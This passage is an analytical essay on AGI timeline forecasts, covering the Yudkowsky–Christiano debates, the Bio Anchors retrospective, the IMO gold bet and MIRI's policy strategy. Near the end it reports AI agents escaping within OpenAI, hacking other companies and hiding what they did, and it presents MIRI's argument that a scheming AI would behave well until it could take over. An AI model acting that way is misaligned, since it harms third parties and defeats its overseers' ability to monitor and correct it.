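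The Moravec example drew the most criticism in the comments. Christiano called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable. He read Moravec as predicting that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030, with transformative AI arriving somewhere between those years. Another commenter cited a passage in *Mind Children* (1988) headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The writer gwern added that Moravec thought researchers needed cheap hardware before the work could properly begin. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his views between 1988 and 1998, but Christiano was relying on the 1988 book.

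If the critics are right, Moravec's forecast has not failed, and 2028 is close to what some of the best-informed forecasters now expect. The forecast could still turn out to be right by luck, but Yudkowsky can't use it as his standard example of a hardware forecast that turned out to be wrong.

### The number that was wrong

Alexander (2026) returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that most of the calculation had held up. Spending on AI and the price of computing had moved roughly as Cotra expected. Her highest and lowest anchors were implausible in hindsight, but they cancelled out. Her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

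The 30% came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress towards something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested that the benchmark instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while algorithms at the frontier were improving much faster. A gain of 200% a year would halve the computation needed about every seven and a half months. Cotra had warned that her estimate of algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

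Alexander takes the corrected figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used data from the research group Epoch AI. In these figures, effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. In the simplified formula above, this shortens the wait from about 22 years to about 12 and moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Crox put the new figures into a fuller model that Tom Davidson had developed from Cotra's, and got 2030.

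The 10.7-fold growth is the product of a factor of 3.6 from more computing power and a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms, or about 54% and 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Shulman was right that hardware mattered more, but the difference was small.

Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s looked too late, and he aimed his Go example at the number that turned out to be wrong. Alexander credits other critics with spotting this weakness, but Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit. He was less successful on the future of deep learning. Alexander finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. The closest is the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they can compute for longer before answering. Today's models are not simply larger copies of GPT-3, so nobody has cleanly tested his guess about a scaled-up version, but the field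 needed a smaller change than he thought.

His broader claim, that such calculations are worthless, now looks too strong. Researchers can measure part of the growth in knowledge, and correcting a single input removes most of the apparent error. But in 2020 Cotra got the wrong number from the best measurement available, and she had no way of knowing how wrong it was. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with other forecasts but remains unconfirmed because AGI has not yet arrived. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as METR's November assessment suggests, a model that assumes a fixed growth rate will give dates that are too late.

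### Smooth or abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether any trend would continue up to AGI. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and that scaling it up over the coming decades would increase its impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, AI would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

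As a test, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until AI suddenly killed everyone. He pointed out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build things, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. If Christiano is right, people will have several years of warning from faster economic growth.

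Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle this. Yudkowsky named outcomes he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model, but a bet on those might not pay out until just before the end of the world. They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days.

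*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet, with no money at stake, on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

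In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, though neither solved problem 6. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own model. A year earlier DeepMind had reached silver, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Christiano conceded the forecast.

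### What the gold medal showed

Yudkowsky won, though he had thought a gold medal unlikely and given it a probability of only 16%. That was twice Christiano's 8%, so an observer who started out trusting them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this evidence alone. Had there been no gold, the same observer would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano worked this out in advance and warned that even this update might be too large, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. He guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%. Yudkowsky may therefore not have seen anything that people in deep learning had missed.

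The 2025 contest was also unusually favourable to AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. On a scale where the hardest problems get 50, Chen rated five of the six problems 25 or below and the sixth 50. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated that low. Existing models could already solve problems about as hard as those five, and no AI system got even partial credit on the sixth. Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed better reliability but no new ability. Christiano had raised his estimate from 4% to 8% after noticing how much a medal depends on the difficulty of that year's problems.

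Even so, he had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The result was a poor guide to what AI would do next in mathematics. Shortly after it, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. By the next year, as Patel noted, AI could solve Millennium Prize problems.

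The IMO gold also doesn't settle whether progress is smooth. A forum comment, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, argues that the result was on trend. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 20 minutes. The commenter allowed for nine months of further progress, with the length of task doubling every three months, and got 160 minutes, comfortably more than the 90 available for each Olympiad problem. But the commenter had started from a four-month doubling time and shortened it to three for mathematics. A four-month doubling time gives 95 minutes, only slightly more than 90.

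Another commenter was suspicious of calling something predictable after it had happened. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he expected people in 2040 to say that everything since 2020 had been on trend, even though nobody had known in advance which trend to follow. The o3 figures existed before the contest, so somebody could have made this forecast in the spring of 2025, but not in 2021, when the two men first gave their probabilities. As Christiano wrote a few months later, there was almost no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate.

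## If the date is unknown, what should be done now?

On 1 April 2022, four months after *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI the goals its makers intend, or even try very hard. Since survival looked unattainable, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

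Readers couldn't tell how serious he was. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Near the end of the post, an imagined reader asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" in a way that suggests the opposite. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that answer were jokes and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Not everyone at MIRI was as gloomy. In the colleague's survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

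Yudkowsky gives no date for AGI in the post. He assumes only that it will arrive before anyone knows how to align it. He expected DeepMind to destroy the world before Christiano's alignment methods could work. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to do it "a year(?) later". Someone who thinks alignment will take several decades can conclude that AGI will arrive first without knowing whether it is five or twenty-five years away. But the argument then depends on an estimate of how long alignment will take, and Yudkowsky can't calculate that any better than he can calculate when AGI will arrive.

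### Measuring effort by the odds of survival

Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are

p / (1 − p),

and a project earns one point, or one bit, each time it doubles them. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 takes the odds from 1:2 to 1:1, which is a doubling. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% takes the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which is almost exactly a doubling too. Both projects earn one bit, although the first adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds a tenth of a point.

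Anyone who only wants humanity to survive should care about the percentage points, and by that measure the first project is 167 times as good. Log-odds are still a reasonable guide for choosing between projects at a given moment, because whatever raises the odds most also raises the probability most. They also make small contributions easier to take seriously. Doubling the odds ten times would take a 0.1% chance of survival to about 51%, though Yudkowsky tells readers not to get their hopes up.

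The measure is less useful for deciding how hard to work, since one bit adds far more to the chance of survival when the odds are even than when survival is very unlikely. Yudkowsky knew this, writing that he fought hardest when survival seemed around 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

Yudkowsky did not want people to respond to bad odds with desperate schemes. He warned against assuming something unlikely just because everyone will die if it's false. People who make one such assumption tend to make more. If someone makes three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, there is less than a 1% chance that the world they are planning for is the real one. The same warning applies to dates. A researcher whose project needs thirty years shouldn't assume that AGI is thirty years away just because the project would be useless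 otherwise.

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts for the sake of argument that the odds are terrible and that people should try to improve them. He objects to the slogan "die with dignity" because he finds it depressing and doubts it would make him work better. In card games, an out is a card that can still win the game for a losing player. "Play to your outs" is more encouraging, but it is also closer to the habit Yudkowsky was warning about, because a player with one out left has to play as if that card will come.

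### MIRI turns to governments

By the end of 2020 Soares had written that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

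Bourgon explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. They already thought AGI might be close, but the new models made it more plausible to them that someone could build it with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and politicians were also taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a 2023 Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with a better chance. The 2022 post used the same reasoning but framed it in terms of dignity.

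According to a footnote to the announcement, MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when AGI would arrive, and got a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. One person said 52 years, but most said fewer than ten. So MIRI's researchers were willing to give a collective median of about 2032, while Yudkowsky had said only that his own median seemed to fall well before 2050.

In May 2024 MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI expected normal politics to reduce any weaker proposal to an ineffective compromise. It therefore chose to be blunt, accepting that some people might ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hoped to gain a lasting reputation for honesty. This is a slow way to gain influence, which is odd given that the same document said "the clock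 is ticking". MIRI argued that many other groups were already trying the diplomatic approach, and that only the full message could motivate the drastic measures it wanted.

MIRI also made a smaller request, for an "off-switch", meaning the international agreements, controls on computing hardware and procedures that would let governments stop AI development if they later decided to. This suits an unknown date because governments can do the slow preparation now and decide later whether to stop. But they still have to decide in time, and MIRI does not expect a clear sign of when to act. It declined to work on demonstrations of frightening AI abilities partly because it thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the ones that worry it most, it will be too late.

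Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for after a halt would take much longer. They think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter, for instance by copying human minds into computers, so that the smarter humans could work on alignment. One reader of the January announcement objected that copying minds was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. If those guesses are right, the plan can work only if governments halt AI soon and keep it halted for decades. MIRI therefore doesn't need to know when ASI would otherwise arrive, but its strategy depends on governments acting before then.

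### How MIRI describes the time left

MIRI has described its expectations in words more often than in numbers. In its 2025 text *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, MIRI writes that it would not be surprised if ASI came in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. MIRI says it has no sophisticated formal method for calculating a year, and bases its guess on how much AI has improved with better algorithms and more computing power. It cites AlphaGo as a success that came surprisingly early, and the last rare failures of self-driving cars as a problem that took surprisingly long to fix.

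The same text reports Yudkowsky's guess that ASI needs between zero and two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT. This guess is compatible with almost all of MIRI's range of two to twenty years. If ASI needs no more such innovations, it could arrive as soon as companies have scaled up and refined what they already have. Suppose instead that it needs two, and that the next advance of that size after the transformer was letting models compute for longer, around 2024. Such advances would then come about seven years apart, and two more would take about fourteen years.

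MIRI's *The Problem*, which it put on its website in February 2025 and reposted that August, uses slightly different words. MIRI writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. The early end of this range sounds sooner, but MIRI had also written in the other text that nothing ruled out ASI within the next year. The late end is the same, though MIRI states it with a little less confidence.

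In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their argument as "one easy call", that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Soares has since compared this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure to lose but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

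A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had changed. AI agents had begun to automate programming tasks that took people hours. Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in July, agents that had escaped within OpenAI hacked other companies.

Soares gave a clearer figure the following month. Asked on a podcast whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. This implies a higher probability that ASI will exist by then. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. If that chance were exactly 90%, Soares's answer would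 imply at least a 56% chance of ASI within the decade.

MIRI's description of when AGI might arrive has narrowed only slightly. In January 2024 Bourgon described AGI as possibly only a few years away and no longer likely to be thirty or more. By 2025 the upper end had dropped to twenty years. Soares is more definite, but his better-than-even chance of extinction by 2036 is no more alarming than the researchers' 2023 median of about 2032 for AGI. Forecasters outside MIRI changed their estimates much more in November 2026. Soares's behaviour has changed even less than his statements. He stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed.

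### When the date changes the plan

MIRI concludes that governments must act before it is clear how much time is left. The constant-chance model, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, offers a simple way to check whether the date matters as little as this implies. Soares's 50% in ten years corresponds to about 7% a year, so 5% and 10% are sensible values to try. The table also includes 43% a year, which corresponds to a median fifteen months away.

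| Chance of AGI each year | AGI arrives before a one-year plan ends | Before a five-year plan ends | Before a ten-year plan ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 43% | 43% | 94% | 99.6% |

Someone with a useful five-year plan should start now, whether the yearly chance of AGI arriving is 5% or 10%. Waiting a year for a better forecast would make it more likely that AGI arrives before the plan is finished. MIRI is right that the exact date matters little for this decision.

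Choosing between plans is different, because the better plan can depend on how likely AGI is each year. Suppose a plan is worthless unless it finishes before AGI arrives. A ten-year plan then has to do 1 / (1 − p)^9 times as much good as a one-year plan to be worth choosing, where p is now the yearly chance of AGI. That is 1.6 times as much if p is 5% and 2.6 times if p is 10%, and plenty of slow projects could do that much good. If p is 43%, the ten-year plan has to do about 150 times as much good, which hardly any slow projects could do.

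The 43% comes from Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he put his median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. He concludes that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. He thinks most people in non-technical AI safety jobs are pursuing plans that won't produce results by then.

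He recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. He would turn to Congress or the president if an incident about ten times as severe as July's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face happened within six months. He would have technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and investigate incidents to provide a basis for a pause. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon.

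Jurkovic's list of priorities does not include an agreement between the major powers, which is MIRI's main goal. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that a cautious company that stops does nothing to stop the incautious ones. Both positions are reasonable. The aim of stopping ASI may be the same on either timeline, but the best choice of whom to lobby depends largely on the date. At 7% a year, it makes sense to spend several years convincing governments. At 43%, getting a few leading companies to slow down may be the only thing anyone can finish in time, even if it solves less of the problem.

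Jurkovic's conclusion depends heavily on how sure he is. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that his figure of 43% a year is right, and a 20% chance that the yearly chance of AGI is only 5%. The ten-year plan then needs to be only about five times as good as the one-year plan, because it still has a fair chance of finishing if AGI turns out to be slow. A little doubt about short timelines therefore makes some slow projects much easier to justify. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the related complaint that people working on existential risk put too much of their effort into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, at the expense of plans that would help if it takes longer.

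Jurkovic's forecasts are a good reason to keep some of that doubt. In December 2024 he wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which set his median for AGI at 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. On 17 November, in an edit to the same post, he moved it back to about the end of 2027. Each change was a reasonable response to evidence, but anyone who had chosen a project to fit his February date would have had to reconsider it nine months later, and many useful projects take longer than that to start.

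There is also a reason to hurry that does not depend on the forecast. According to Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Christiano stresses that timelines are highly uncertain but worries that AI companies are so insecure that rival states could steal their models and discoveries. A theft would make it harder to stop AI development even after people realised how dangerous it was. MIRI similarly expects a shutdown to become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI. If they are right, each year of delay makes a halt harder, even if AGI is decades away.

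### Whether the case for acting can be tested

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could show it to be wrong. Its essay, which a critic reposted with objections as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard version of that case.

This is too strong. MIRI would be surprised if ASI were still more than twenty years away, so the absence of ASI in the late 2040s would count against its view. And if somebody built an ASI by present methods and everyone lived, the book's main claim would be false. But that second test requires people to do what the book says not to do. Until someone builds an ASI, supporters and critics have to argue from weaker AIs.

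Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already explained in *The Problem* why they don't find well-behaved AIs reassuring. An AI with no real chance of taking over is in a very different position from one that has such a chance, and even a fairly unintelligent schemer would know to behave until its chance came. They compare relying on this good behavior to judging whether somebody can be trusted with power by watching them play a board game. The argument is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test on present systems, because an AI that shares human goals would look the same as one that is hiding its own.

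Soares has not been entirely consistent about this. He told the podcast that the Hugging Face hack made him more hopeful, since the public could see some of what he had been warning about and nobody seemed to have suffered permanent damage. Gioino writes that about 700 OpenAI agents took part and that many of them tried to hide what they had done. If the hack is evidence for his view, then a year without any such incident would have been evidence against it. If he had been 90% sure that such an incident would happen, a year without one should have lowered his confidence nine times as much as the hack raised it.

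Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also disputed the niceness of current AIs when they debated in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for the full automation of work was 2040. They still agreed that the world needs a plan at either probability, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks a global treaty will be necessary.
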